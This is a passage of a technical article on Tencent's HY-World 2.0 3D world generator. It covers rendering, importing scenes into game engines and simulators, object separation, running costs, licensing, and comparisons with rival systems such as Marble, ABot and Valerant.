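WorldLens is Tencent's software for exploring these scenes. Tencent Hunyuan's *Technical highlights from HY-World 2.0* describes it as a fast splat renderer that supports lighting and collisions and doesn't depend on a particular game engine. The abstract of Tencent's technical report also mentions "automatic IBL lighting" and "training-rendering co-design", but the report has no section on WorldLens. "Co-design" may refer to choices such as fixed colours and fewer splats, which make a scene faster to draw. The *HY-World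 2.0* model card doesn't include WorldLens in its release list, so people who download the models need another renderer.

IBL stands for image-based lighting, which uses a panorama as the light source for objects that a developer adds to a scene. The brightness of a matt surface is

B = (a / π) · ∫ L(ω) · max(0, n · ω) dω

where a is the share of light the surface reflects, L(ω) is the panorama's brightness in direction ω, and n is the surface normal. The integral adds up the light from every direction, and light that arrives at a shallow angle counts for less.

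Suppose the sky has a brightness of 1 and the ground 0.2, and the character's jacket reflects half the light. The shoulders face straight up and receive light only from the sky, so their brightness is 0.5. The chest faces sideways and receives equal shares from sky and ground, which average 0.6, so its brightness is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This shading makes the character look as if it belongs in the courtyard.

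HY-World 2.0 already generates a suitable panorama, though Tencent doesn't say whether WorldLens uses it. One panorama records the light at only one point, so a character who steps into the shadow of a wall would stay as bright as in the sun. Ordinary image files also can't store how much brighter the sun is than the sky around it, which makes the lighting too soft unless the software corrects for it. Image-based lighting affects only the character, so the renderer has to darken the splats on the paving separately to show the character's shadow.

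### Importing a world into an engine or simulator

Tencent Hunyuan's *We’re open-sourcing HY-World 2.0* (2026) promises "editable 3D worlds for Unity and Unreal Engine", the two most widely used game engines. The model card also lists Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and Blender, which it calls a game engine. Blender is actually modelling software, useful for cleaning up a mesh or converting it to another format.

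For a reconstructed scene, Tencent's documentation lists a splat file, `gaussians.ply`, and a coloured point cloud, `points.ply`. PLY is a general format for points and polygons, so a program that ignores the splats' size, rotation and opacity can still open the splat file, but it will show only dots. WorldMirror 2.0 doesn't predict a mesh, so a developer who wants collisions in a reconstructed scene has to build a mesh from the points or depth maps. For a generated world, the last stage of the pipeline provides the mesh.

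A developer has to load the splats and the mesh separately. The bottom row of this table gives the position of the end of the sofa from the first section, which was (1.19, 0.58, 4.34) in Tencent's order of right, down and forward.

| | Unity | Unreal Engine | Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splats | Usually need a plug-in | Usually need a plug-in | Need conversion to USD, the simulator's scene format, and a renderer that supports splats |
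| Mesh | Import as FBX or OBJ and add a Mesh Collider | Import as a static mesh and use its triangles for collisions | Convert to USD and add a static collider |
| Axes | Right, up, forward | Forward, right, up | Forward, left, up |
| Units | Metres | Centimetres | Metres |
| End of the sofa | (1.19, −0.58, 4.34) | (434, 119, −58) | (4.34, −1.19, −0.58) |

Import tools often convert the axes automatically, but a splat plug-in and a mesh importer may convert them differently, which leaves the invisible walls at an angle to the visible ones. Moving the world to Unity or Unreal also mirrors the coordinates, so the software has to convert each splat's rotation as well as its position.

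The rest of the work is similar in all three programs:

1. Check the scale against something of known size. If a 2-metre door measures only 1.6 metres, enlarge the splats and the mesh by 1.25.
2. Hide the mesh but leave its collisions on.
3. Make sure the collisions use the actual triangles. Physics software can also wrap a mesh in a simple convex shape, which has no hollows. Around a whole room, that shape would fill the room and leave the character nowhere to stand.
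4. Add a character or robot, a camera, and lights for any new objects.
5. Build a navigation mesh if computer-controlled characters need to find their way around.

The model card's phrase "directly importable" is fair for the files, but much of the work of making a playable level remains, including adding sounds, goals and rules.

### What "editable" and "real physics" mean here

In the model card, Tencent describes the output as "fully editable", with "real physics collision" and "accurate lighting". A developer can crop or recolour the scene, delete floaters or add new objects. A ball dropped onto the courtyard's car would bounce off the mesh, and the physics engine would calculate the bounce as it does in any other game.

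But the car wouldn't move, however hard the ball hit it, because the mesh is one fixed surface with no masses or moving parts. Unlike HY-World 1.0, version 2.0 doesn't keep objects separate, so a developer who wants to move the car has to cut it out of both the mesh and the splats. The car also needs its own collision shape, because many physics engines can't use an arbitrary triangle mesh for a moving object.

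Opening a door is harder because the developer needs a separate door with a back, an edge and a hinge, and something to show behind it. If the door was shut in the panorama, HY-World 2.0 had no view of the next room to build from.

Lighting has a similar problem because each splat has one fixed colour, which combines the colour of the surface with the light that fell on it. A patch of wall with a brightness of 0.3 could be pale plaster that reflects 60 per cent of the light and stands in half-shadow, or darker plaster that reflects 30 per cent and stands in full light. If the developer adds a lamp that only removes the shadow, the pale plaster should brighten to 0.6 and the darker plaster should stay at 0.3, but the splats don't contain the information to tell the two apart. When the developer moves the car, its old shadow also stays on the paving.

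The technical report's title includes the word "simulating", which is its least accurate description of HY-World 2.0. The model creates a 3D world in which another program can run a simulation. It doesn't predict what happens there, so the water in a fountain stays still, and a glass on a table won't break unless a developer programs it to.

### Splitting a finished world into objects

*WorldAct* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates the objects in an existing splat scene. The system takes about an hour per scene on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

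WorldAct first moves a camera through the scene and records a video. Qwen3.6-Plus, a vision-language model, identifies objects in selected frames that a person might want to move, such as a jar or a pillow. SAM3 then outlines each object in the video. These outlines are flat, so WorldAct has to work out which splats belong to each object.

It gives every splat a score s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the scores to minimise

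L = Σ [−M · M̂ + λ · (1 − M) · M̂], with M̂ = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

The first sum covers the pixels of all the views, and the second covers the splats at one pixel. M is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside it, wᵢ is how much splat i contributes to the pixel, and λ sets the penalty for including background. Raising one splat's score lowers the loss if

(its total contribution inside the outlines) > λ · (its total contribution outside them)

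Suppose a splat on the edge of a pillow contributes 40 units inside the outlines and 15 outside. With λ = 1 it joins the pillow, because 40 is more than 15. With λ = 3 it stays with the sofa, because 3 × 15 = 45, which is more than 40.

The extracted pillow is often incomplete because the part that touched the sofa was hidden. WorldAct therefore uses the extracted splats only to record where the pillow was. The vision-language model picks the clearest view, and SAM3D, a model that builds a whole object from one picture, makes a new pillow with its own splats and mesh. WorldAct then adjusts the new pillow's position, rotation and size to match the original pillow's outlines, with penalties for floating above the sofa or sinking into it.

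To fill the hole in the background, a video model paints in the missing areas, a depth model estimates their distance, and WorldAct adds splats there. WorldAct also builds a new collision mesh and flattens the floors, walls and ceilings in it, which should help objects stand steadily.

Hu and colleagues tested WorldAct on four scenes from HY-World 2.0 and six from Marble, a commercial world generator from World Labs. WorldAct separated 71 per cent of the movable objects in the HY-World scenes and 79 per cent in the Marble scenes. Without the vision-language model, the figures were 8 and 24 per cent. The objects it missed remained part of the background, so a user could not move them.

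The conversion also makes whole scenes look slightly worse. Twenty people rated the Marble scenes from 1 to 5. The average for individual objects rose from 2.49 to 3.75, because the new objects were more complete, but the average for whole scenes fell from 4.41 to 4.13. The participants didn't rate the HY-World scenes, but Hu and colleagues compared one view of each before and after conversion. They found a PSNR of 25.53 decibels, which means the typical pixel changed by about 5 per cent of the full brightness range.

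They also placed a simulated robot arm in a converted scene in Isaac Sim. The arm's control model, trained to grasp objects in other simulated scenes, failed all ten attempts to pick up a cup and all ten with a thin bottle. They then used a scripted controller to collect 24 successful examples for each object, and trained the model further on 20 of each. Afterwards the arm picked up the cup in all ten attempts and the bottle in seven. A converted scene can therefore supply useful training examples, but the second test repeated the starting conditions of the first, so it doesn't show how the arm would do in another room or in the real world.

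Hu and colleagues set mass and friction by hand. WorldAct handles only rigid objects, so it could separate a cupboard from the wall, but the cupboard's doors wouldn't open.

### Making the objects separately from the start

Splitting a world after it is generated means removing objects and then generating most of them again. A Tencent team avoided this in WorldClaw, which makes the ground first and then the objects (Guo, Li and colleagues, *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale*, 2026). WorldClaw's AI agents build outdoor worlds from text, using other models and Blender as tools.

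An image generator draws a coloured map of the terrain, with one colour for each type. Every region has a base height plus its own bumps and landforms, such as dunes or terraces. Near a border, WorldClaw takes a weighted average of the neighbouring heights:

H = Σ mᵣ · hᵣ

where hᵣ is the height that region r would have at that point and mᵣ is its weight. If a riverbank at 2 metres has a weight of 0.75 and a cliff at 30 metres has 0.25, the ground is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 30 = 9 metres high, which turns the border into a slope.

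To add a village, WorldClaw renders an empty piece of ground and has an image model paint houses onto it. SAM3 cuts out each house, and SAM3D turns it into a mesh. To put the house in the right place, WorldClaw sends a ray from the camera through its position in the picture and finds where the ray meets the ground. The house must also look as large as it did in the picture, so WorldClaw multiplies its size by

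s = (Z_ground / Z_object) · (f_object / f_ground)

where the Zs are distances from the ground camera and from the camera that SAM3D assumed, and the fs are the two cameras' focal lengths. If SAM3D placed the house 2 metres from its camera, the ground is 40 metres away and the focal lengths are equal, the house grows 20 times.

An agent then renders the scene from several angles and looks for faults. If a house hangs over a slope, the agent can lower it or flatten the ground under it. It can also send a poor mesh to Hunyuan3D for better geometry and textures. In the finished world, every house is a separate textured mesh that a designer can move or replace.

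Making each object separately takes time, and the total grows with the number of objects. Guo and colleagues found that open language models often failed to write working terrain programs, so they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Their evidence for the worlds' quality is a set of pictures, none of them from HY-World 2.0. WorldClaw's objects lack reliable joints, separate parts and rules for interaction, so its doors don't open either. The researchers say that a large game world still needs systems for navigation, physics and interaction, and suggest connecting WorldClaw to an engine such as Unreal.

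Hyper3D WorldGen, which the Shanghai company Deemos launched on 1 September 2026, starts from a picture and adds physical properties. 智东西's *一张图生成3D梦中情房，桌椅摆件随心换，又一世界生成模型来了* (2026) describes a demonstration using a photograph of an office washroom. The system recognised the tap, a plate and some fruit, previewed single objects in two to three seconds, and rebuilt the scene in two to three minutes. It works out which objects touch, support or hang from others. It then makes the movable objects as meshes, which gives them solid shapes, and the background as splats, which keeps it detailed.

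A feature called SimReady estimates each object's mass, size and friction. In the demonstration, the fruit rolled into the sink when pushed. The company's chief technology officer, Zhang Qixuan, told 智东西 that the estimates are based on an object's volume, appearance and surroundings, and aren't accurate enough for precision engineering.

Small errors in these numbers can matter. Mass is density times volume, so an apple modelled 10 per cent too large in every dimension comes out 33 per cent too heavy. A box on a tilted board starts to slide when the tangent of the angle exceeds the friction coefficient, which is at about 17 degrees for a coefficient of 0.3 and 27 degrees for 0.5. Such errors hardly matter in a game, but a robot trained with the wrong friction may grip a real box too loosely. So far, WorldGen mainly supports rigid objects, without joints, soft materials or liquids.

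### Use in games and robot training

At launch, Tencent named no game that used HY-World 2.0. Lin suggests that players could eventually use such technology to make their own maps from simple prompts, but for now the system suits prototypes best. A designer can walk through a street to judge its size and sight lines without moving anything in it, then have artists rebuild the parts that players will touch.

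A July 2026 copy of the model card on Hugging Face lists 2,559 downloads in the previous month. This is a rough measure of interest, because some of these may be repeat downloads or brief trials, and the count doesn't include people who used Tencent's website.

For robots, a static world is most useful for practising movement. A wheeled robot can learn to cross the courtyard without hitting the car, and the splats give its simulated camera a detailed view. However, the splats and the mesh may not match. If a thin railing is missing from the mesh, the camera still shows it 2 metres away, but a simulated distance sensor that uses the mesh measures 5 metres to the wall behind it, and the robot could learn that it can drive through railings.

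Robots that handle objects need more than this. *3DGS Support*, from the simulation software company Motphys, describes a common arrangement in which splats provide the background, meshes represent the robot and everything it handles, and image-based lighting makes the two match. HY-World 2.0 could supply the background, as could NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0, which the company says exports splats or meshes. The developer would still have to add the objects, or extract them with a system like WorldAct.

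Deemos is working with Motphys and the robotics company D-Robotics on a similar arrangement. WorldGen makes the scenes, Motphys adapts them for simulation, and D-Robotics provides computing power and development tools. Zhang told 智东西 that WorldGen's uses in robotics, games, film and virtual reality were mostly still in internal testing or technical trials. He expects robot training to combine simulated and real data, because generated scenes can quickly add new objects and layouts but won't fully replace real-world recordings.

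## Running cost, release dates and licence

A studio that wants worlds for a game or for robot training can use Tencent's website or run HY-World 2.0 on its own hardware. On NVIDIA H20 data-centre GPUs, one world takes nearly 12 minutes. *HY-World 2.0* gives the time for each stage:

| Stage | Seconds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 15 | 2% |
| Route planning | 182 | 26% |
| New views | 286 | 40% |
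| Reconstruction and alignment | 102 | 14% |
| Fitting the splats | 127 | 18% |
| Total | 712 | 100% |

The paper's text gives the total as 10 minutes, but rounding can't explain a gap of almost two minutes.

Tencent used several GPUs but doesn't say how many, so the cost is harder to estimate. If the test scene had all 35 camera routes, the new views took about 8 seconds per route. WorldStereo 1.0 needed 9 seconds per video on eight GPUs, so eight is a reasonable guess for version 2.0. Running eight GPUs for 712 seconds uses 1.6 GPU-hours, which would cost about $3 at an example price of $2 per GPU-hour. If the 712-second run used only two GPUs, it would cost about 80 cents.

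The panorama is ready after 15 seconds, so a user can reject a bad one without waiting the full 12 minutes for the finished scene, though some faults show up only in that scene. One set of GPUs running around the clock could make about 121 worlds a day, which may be why Tencent described the free website as "Very Crowded Now" in its April model card.

### How Tencent shortened the run

Distillation probably saves the most, by cutting WorldStereo's denoising to four steps. Tencent also splits the tokens of one job among several GPUs (sequence parallelism). The GPUs lose some time exchanging information for attention, so four of them made WorldMirror 2.0 only 2.9 times faster on 128 images.

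Tencent names panorama generation, Keyframe-VAE, WorldStereo 2.0 and WorldMirror 2.0 as models that it runs this way. The stages that use them take 403 seconds in total, while route planning and splat fitting take the other 309. If extra GPUs speed up only the first group, and do so perfectly, then k times as many GPUs give a total time of

T = 309 + 403 / k

Doubling the number of GPUs would cut the run to about 510 seconds, but adding more could not bring it below 309 seconds. Route planning also runs neural networks, so Tencent may be able to speed up part of that stage too.

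Using less precise numbers also saves memory and computing time. In a common 8-bit format (FP8), the values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0625 apart, so 0.73 becomes 0.75. The usual 16-bit format for AI models stores 0.73 as about 0.7305. The 8-bit version takes half the memory, and recent GPUs can multiply such numbers about twice as fast. Mixed-precision software keeps the more sensitive calculations at higher precision. SageAttention2 uses 4-bit or 8-bit numbers for attention, after smoothing out unusually large values that would cause big rounding errors.

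Tencent also uses step caching, which reuses some results from the previous denoising step, since successive steps often calculate nearly the same thing. This probably helps less in WorldStereo 2.0, because its four steps differ more from each other than forty would. Tencent gives no times for the full pipeline without these methods, so their separate contributions are unknown.

### When a stored world becomes cheaper than video

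The *HY-World 2.0* model card contrasts the model's "one-time generation" cost with the cost of video models, which grows the longer someone plays. WorldPlay, Tencent's own video world model, needs eight H800 GPUs for as long as a visitor explores. If HY-World 2.0 used eight H20s, generating one world took roughly as much GPU time as 12 minutes of exploring in WorldPlay.

An H800 can do over six times as many calculations per second as an H20, so the stored world and the video use the same amount of computation after about two minutes of viewing. Video may be cheaper for a place that one person will look at for 30 seconds, but the stored world is cheaper beyond two minutes. The model card says that consumer GPUs can render it in real time, so visitors can run it on their own computers. Its advantage grows with the number of visitors, because they can all use the same file.

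### Who can run the models

Making a world takes far more memory than viewing one. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, which gives these minimum sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-Pano-2 | 80 billion | 160 GB | 80 GB |
| HY-Pano-2-Qwen | 425 million | 0.85 GB | 0.43 GB |
| WorldStereo-2 | 17 billion | 34 GB | 17 GB |
| WorldMirror-2 | 1.2 billion | 2.4 GB | 1.2 GB |

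HY-Pano-2 has 80 billion parameters, so at 16 bits it needs at least two H20s, which have 96 GB of memory each. At 8 bits it might just fit on one. The model is the same size as Tencent's image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0, and the model card thanks the HunyuanImage project, so Tencent probably built HY-Pano-2 from HunyuanImage 3.0. HunyuanImage 3.0 uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces computation, but all 80 billion still have to be in memory.

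The 425 million parameters of HY-Pano-2-Qwen are very probably an add-on to a larger model. The name points to Qwen-Image, Alibaba's image generator, which has about 20 billion parameters. A common way to adapt such a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 3,072 rows and columns, it holds 9.4 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they hold 393,000, or about 4 per cent as many. The 425 million parameters equal about 2 per cent of Qwen-Image's total, which is plausible for an adapter but would be surprisingly small for a complete panorama generator. If they are an adapter, the user also needs Qwen-Image itself, which takes about 40 GB at 16 bits.

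WorldStereo-2 doesn't fit on a 32 GB gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, unless the user converts it to 8-bit precision. That leaves only 15 GB for processing the images, and generation would still be slow. If Tencent used eight GPUs, a single H20 would need up to 38 minutes just to generate the new views.

WorldMirror-2 is the easiest to run. Its weights are small, but at 16-bit precision it needs 15.1 GB of GPU memory in total for 32 images and 25.1 GB for 64. A 24 GB card could therefore reconstruct a room from 32 photographs but not from 64 at the same image size.

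The stages are separate programs, so a user can load one model at a time. The published pipeline starts from a finished panorama, so someone with a smaller computer can skip HY-Pano-2 and use a panorama from another generator or a 360-degree camera. The published times probably assume that the models are already in memory, because a drive that reads 7 GB a second would need 23 seconds to load HY-Pano-2's 16-bit weights, longer than Tencent's whole panorama stage takes.

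### What people could reproduce, and when

On 16 April 2026, Tencent released the technical report and the code and weights for WorldMirror 2.0. Anyone with a suitable GPU could reconstruct a real place from photographs and check the model's accuracy on public datasets, but they couldn't generate a world. The April version of the *HY-World 2.0* model card marked the rest as "Coming Soon" and listed two older models as substitutes, HunyuanWorld 1.0 for panoramas and WorldStereo 1.0 for new views. It listed no substitute for WorldNav or the final assembly, so a user would have had to plan camera routes and align depth maps some other way.

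Tencent released HY-Pano 2.0 on 11 May, which let others compare its panoramas with those of rival models. On 18 May it added WorldStereo 2.0's weights and the code for planning routes, generating new views and assembling the scene. From that date, 32 days after the announcement, people outside Tencent could run the whole process from a text prompt to a 3D scene.

Users can't repeat the training. Tencent promises "all model weights, code, and technical details" in the technical report, but the release list covers only inference code, which runs the finished models. The program with "trainer" in its name fits the splats of a single scene and doesn't train any of the neural networks. The list also contains no training data, and Tencent's panoramas and Unreal Engine scenes would be hard to replace.

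This also limits how far others can check the published results. They can test the final WorldStereo 2.0 on new images, but the model card lists only one version. To repeat the comparison between video latents and keyframes, for example, they would have to train the other versions themselves. The list also leaves out the 100 test images and their camera routes, so they can look for the same pattern of results but can't easily reproduce the exact scores.

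The 18 May release is the latest entry in the model card's news. Members of the team have since published work that could replace parts of HY-World 2.0, including WorldExpand for generating new views and SplatAnything for predicting splats.

### The licence

Tencent wrote its own licence for HY-World 2.0 rather than using a standard one such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The Machine Herald's *Tencent Open-Sources HY-World 2.0* (2026) gives its name as "tencent-hy-world-2.0-community". The name resembles those of Tencent's earlier community licences, which impose restrictions that many users of open-source software wouldn't expect.

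The closest precedent is the licence for HunyuanWorld 1.0. According to CGWORLD (2025), a Japanese computer graphics publication, it allows free commercial use outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea for products with up to a million monthly active users. Companies whose products exceed that limit must apply to Tencent for a separate licence.

Tencent (2025) excluded the same three places in its January licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0, which generates single objects, and in its September licence for HunyuanImage 3.0. Both licences open with a notice that the agreement doesn't apply in those places, so someone in Berlin has no permission under either licence, even for a hobby project.

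Version 2.0 probably has the same exclusion, and perhaps the same user limit, but the earlier licences don't prove it. Tencent doesn't restrict every model this way. traeai's *Open-source upgrade unlocked* reports that Tencent released Hy-MT2, a translation model, under Apache 2.0, which has no limits on territory or number of users. A studio in one of the three places can check the licence file for version 2.0 before downloading the weights.

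It should also check whether the licence restricts output. Suppose the studio in Tokyo generates a courtyard and sells the game in France. The sale may be fine if the licence restricts only the models, because the studio ran them in Japan, but the French release may need Tencent's permission if the licence also restricts where people can use the output. AI developers often forbid customers to train competing models on generated material, and a broad clause of that kind could prevent a robotics company from using HY-World 2.0's scenes to train a robot's control model.

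Tencent's licence may not cover everything a user needs, because WorldNav relies on Qwen3-VL, SAM3 and MoGe-2, which come from other organisations and have their own terms.

### Is it open source?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software. *Submission*, a request for the OSI to approve a new licence, summarises two of the definition's criteria: a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. Excluding everyone in the EU, the UK and South Korea breaks the first. A limit on monthly users also conflicts with the definition, because it denies large businesses the rights that small ones get. The licence for HunyuanWorld 1.0 therefore isn't open source in the OSI's sense, and version 2.0's isn't if it has the same terms. ScanCode's licence database classes the licences for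 Hunyuan3D 2.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 as "source-available", which means that people can read the code but may use it only under restrictions.

HY-World 2.0 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, whatever its licence permits, because Tencent has published the weights and the code for running the models but not the code for training them. The OSI published this separate definition for AI systems in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

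Many AI developers use "open source" more loosely, for any model whose weights people can download. Tencent's claim fits that usage, but "open weights" is more accurate. Outside researchers can run and study the models, and could adapt them to new data with their own training code, but they can't rebuild them from scratch.

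## How it compares with other 3D world generators

In *HY-World 2.0*, Tencent claims the best results among open systems and calls them "comparable to the closed-source model Marble". Marble comes from World Labs, a company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues founded in 2024.

### Marble and its successor

According to *Marble* (2025), World Labs opened Marble to the public on 12 November 2025, two months after a first preview. Like HY-World 2.0, Marble turns text, images or video into a 3D world and exports splats and meshes. Since January 2026, according to World Labs' *release notes*, Marble has scaled each world roughly to real-world units, set it on the ground and offered a choice of two coordinate systems. With HY-World 2.0, developers have to check the scale and axes themselves after export. Marble's users can also extend a world, combine several worlds and record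 a camera flight through the result.

Tencent tested Marble 1.0 as it stood on 30 March 2026. Three days later, World Labs added Marble 1.1 and 1.1 Plus. Rubloff reports in *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus* that the company recommends version 1.1 as the default. Tencent's comparison was already a version behind when HY-World 2.0 came out on 16 April.

World Labs now presents Atlas as its latest model and offers it through web tools and an API. The company announced Atlas on 1 September and released it on 12 November, according to its list of posts, *Research & Insights*.

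World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single network that does the work HY-World 2.0 divides among its panorama, keyframe and depth models. Each input image has a camera pose. The network generates one new image or depth map at a time, using everything that came before, and the results can be converted into a point cloud or splats. World Labs says Atlas will also power future versions of Marble.

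World Labs tested Atlas against five video models by asking people which one followed a camera path better. Between 75 and 94 per cent chose Atlas, depending on the rival. Atlas received the path as exact camera positions, while the others received a description in words. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The test didn't include WorldStereo 2.0, which also accepts exact positions and would have been a closer match. In a second test on seven reconstruction datasets, Atlas had an average relative error of 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the best of five specialised models. One of those models beat Atlas on Tanks and Temples.

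The difference in openness may also shrink. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it had agreed to join the chip company AMD, and that the two were committed to "widely accessible open models".

### Tencent's comparison with Marble

Tencent compared the two systems in two tests, giving both the same panorama in the first and the same ordinary image in the second. In each test, it rendered the finished splats from new positions and printed the pictures side by side. The first test is better for judging 3D quality because neither system can gain from having made a better panorama.

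Tencent reports that Marble's worlds departed from the input even in areas the input clearly showed, and that they became blurred or lost geometry when the camera moved far. Fences, cars, furniture and arcade machines kept their shape better in Tencent's own worlds.

The pictures show that HY-World 2.0 can match or beat Marble 1.0 on some scenes. But Tencent chose which scenes to print and gives no scores or user study, so Marble could still be better on most scenes.

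Tencent could have run a stronger test by rendering each system's splats from the panorama's viewpoint and calculating the PSNR against the panorama. This would have measured how closely each world followed its input. HY-World 2.0 would probably do well because its last stage fits the splats to the panorama, including any mistakes in it, so Tencent would also need scores for views away from the centre. It could also have asked people to vote, as it did when choosing how to train WorldStereo 2.0.

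Tencent calls HY-World 2.0's results comparable to Marble's in the abstract, but says in the section with the pictures that HY-World 2.0 "outperforms Marble" in detail and geometric consistency. The pictures better support the claim that the results are comparable.

### ABot-3DWorld 0 and panoramic video

Amap, Alibaba's map unit, introduced ABot-3DWorld 0 (ABot) in July 2026. Like HY-World 2.0, it starts with a panorama and a point cloud, but it explores the scene by generating panoramic video. Each clip has 81 frames, and each frame shows all directions, covering as much of the surroundings as about 14 pictures from the sample camera in the first section.

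Turning a panoramic camera reveals nothing new, so ABot's camera routes are simpler and only move from place to place. Choosing earlier images for the model's memory is also simpler, because ABot picks up to four panoramas from nearby positions, while HY-World 2.0 has to calculate how much two fields of view overlap. Either method can choose the wrong images when there is a wall between two cameras.

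The disadvantage is lower resolution. A panorama 2,048 pixels wide has fewer than 6 pixels per degree, compared with about 9 near the middle of the sample camera's image. ABot therefore repairs its splats after fitting them. It renders a view, gives an image model both that view and the matching part of the original panorama, and refits the splats to the sharper image the model produces. Two rounds of repair and three of fitting take about 10 minutes on four NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming cards.

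Amap also used reinforcement learning to make the video more consistent. The software estimates how far each pixel moves between two frames, then estimates the movement back again. The error at pixel x is

e(x) = |F(x) + B(x + F(x))|

where F is the forward movement and B the backward one. If a car's door handle moves 12 pixels to the right and the backward estimate brings it 11 pixels to the left, the error is 1 pixel. The reward is

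r = 1 − ē / τ

where ē is the average error and τ is a fixed limit. The software keeps r between 0 and 1.

A video in which nothing moved would get a perfect score, so a second reward is higher for videos that resemble what the model produced before this training. Amap tested the retrained model on 100 scenes outside the training data by fitting splats to each video and comparing the renders with the video's frames. The extra training raised PSNR from 34.11 to 35.30 decibels, reducing the typical mismatch from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent of the brightness range.

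### ABot's scores against HY-World 2.0

Amap then compared its finished worlds with HY-World 2.0's. The table gives the scores for rendered views, and higher is better on every metric. CLIP-IQA+ and Q-Align estimate image quality, and Laion-Aes predicts how attractive people would find an image.

| Scenes | System | Q-Align | CLIP-IQA+ | Laion-Aes | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | HY-World 2.0 | 4.158 | 0.541 | 5.328 | 0.913 |
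| Indoor | ABot | 4.150 | 0.557 | 5.505 | 0.919 |
| Outdoor | HY-World 2.0 | 3.759 | 0.522 | 5.189 | 0.897 |
| Outdoor | ABot | 3.696 | 0.520 | 5.367 | 0.906 |
| All | HY-World 2.0 | 4.076 | 0.535 | 5.314 | 0.911 |
| All | ABot | 4.043 | 0.547 | 5.490 | 0.917 |

HY-World 2.0 is slightly ahead on Q-Align in every group. On CLIP-IQA+, ABot leads indoors and HY-World 2.0 leads outdoors by a tiny margin. ABot's clearest lead is on Laion-Aes, at about 0.18 points. The best and worst models in Tencent's camera-control test differed by 0.64 points on the same measure, so ABot's lead is noticeable but not large.

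*ABot-3DWorld 0* presents the system as the new state of the art among open-source methods, but these results are not enough to support that claim. Amap gives neither the number of test scenes nor any margins of error. All four scores are computed from one image at a time, so they would hardly change if a wall bent as the camera moved past it. ABot's repair step sharpens individual views, which tends to raise such scores.

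If the "all" scores averaged only the indoor and outdoor scenes, every measure would give the same share of indoor scenes. For HY-World 2.0, the Laion-Aes scores give a share of 90 per cent, but the CLIP-IQA+ scores give 67 per cent. Either the full set includes scenes in neither group, or some of the numbers are wrong.

The settings seem mostly fair to HY-World 2.0. Amap ran the public release with its default settings and gave both systems the same inputs. However, Amap apparently made one panorama for each prompt and started both systems from it. If Amap used ABot's panorama generator, the test left out HY-Pano 2.0 and covered only the later stages.

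Amap compared the panorama generators separately, using pictures. It found that its own generator followed the lighting and style of the input photograph more closely, while HY-Pano 2.0 had slightly better texture near the poles and produced more varied open scenes. The results favoring HY-Pano 2.0 are more credible because they go against Amap's interest.

Amap's comparison with Marble also consists of pictures. Amap argues that its advantage is greatest when the user supplies several photographs or a video, because rival systems discard the geometry in these inputs and invent a scene. This criticism doesn't apply to HY-World 2.0, which sends such inputs directly to WorldMirror 2.0 for reconstruction. The pictures for multi-photo and video inputs show only Marble and ABot.

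### Valerant and the user vote

In September 2026, Qiao, Wang and Ma reported the most lopsided result against HY-World 2.0. Their system, Valerant, explores by trying five possible moves at each step, as described in the section on WorldNav. Its video comes from Matrix-Game 3.0, a model that responds to movement commands.

Valerant generates 365 frames per step, keeps the 57 or 97 from the best move, and takes up to 15 steps. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) software estimates the camera's path and adds the new surfaces to a point cloud.

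The estimated scale drifts during a long walk, so the software may start to mistake the floor for an obstacle. To prevent this, Qiao and colleagues measure every height relative to the camera:

h = n · (p − q) / n · (c − q)

Here p is a point in the scene, q is a point on the floor below, c is the camera's position and n is the floor's surface normal. If the camera is 1.6 metres above the floor, the top of a crate 0.8 metres high has a relative height of 0.5. If the map then shrinks by 20 per cent, the heights become 1.28 and 0.64 metres, but their ratio is still 0.5. When the camera gets stuck in a corner, Valerant goes back to an earlier point and avoids the area that trapped it.

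Qiao and colleagues gave Valerant and HY-World 2.0 the same screenshots from the shooting game *VALORANT*. They turned both results into splats and showed five views of each world to human raters and a vision-language model. They did not name the systems to the model. The human raters preferred Valerant in 83.33 per cent of comparisons and HY-World 2.0 in the rest. The model chose Valerant 80 per cent of the time.

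The paper gives no number of scenes or raters. A score of 83.33 per cent is five out of six, so the human result could come from as few as six votes. If raters had no real preference, Valerant would still win at least five of six votes about 11 per cent of the time:

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 0.11

Fifty wins out of 60 would be much stronger evidence, especially if the votes covered many different scenes. If all 60 votes were on the same scene, they would show only that Valerant did better on that scene.

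The test also suits Valerant. Raters are told to consider whether the views form a natural sequence along a camera path, which is how Valerant makes its worlds. They are also told to consider whether the result looks like a high-quality game scene, and every input came from one game. If the five views lay along the path Valerant had followed, they avoided the areas where its map is weakest. Raters may never see what HY-World 2.0 builds behind the starting point, so it may get no credit for that part of the world.

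Using splats for both systems was fair, because the sharper frames of Valerant's original video would have given it an advantage. But Qiao and colleagues don't say which of HY-World 2.0's two panorama models they ran, and the smaller one might well give worse results. Their vote is therefore reasonable evidence that Valerant can make better short walks through scenes like those in *VALORANT*, but not that it makes better worlds in general.

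### Choosing what to generate

All these systems eventually produce an explicit 3D world, but they generate different kinds of images to get there.

| System | What it generates | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 2.0 | Keyframes along many separate routes | Sharp, widely spaced views | Different routes can disagree |
| ABot | Panoramic video | Every frame shows all directions | Few pixels per degree |
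| Lyra 2.0 and Valerant | Walkthrough video | Smooth changes between frames | Errors build up along the way |
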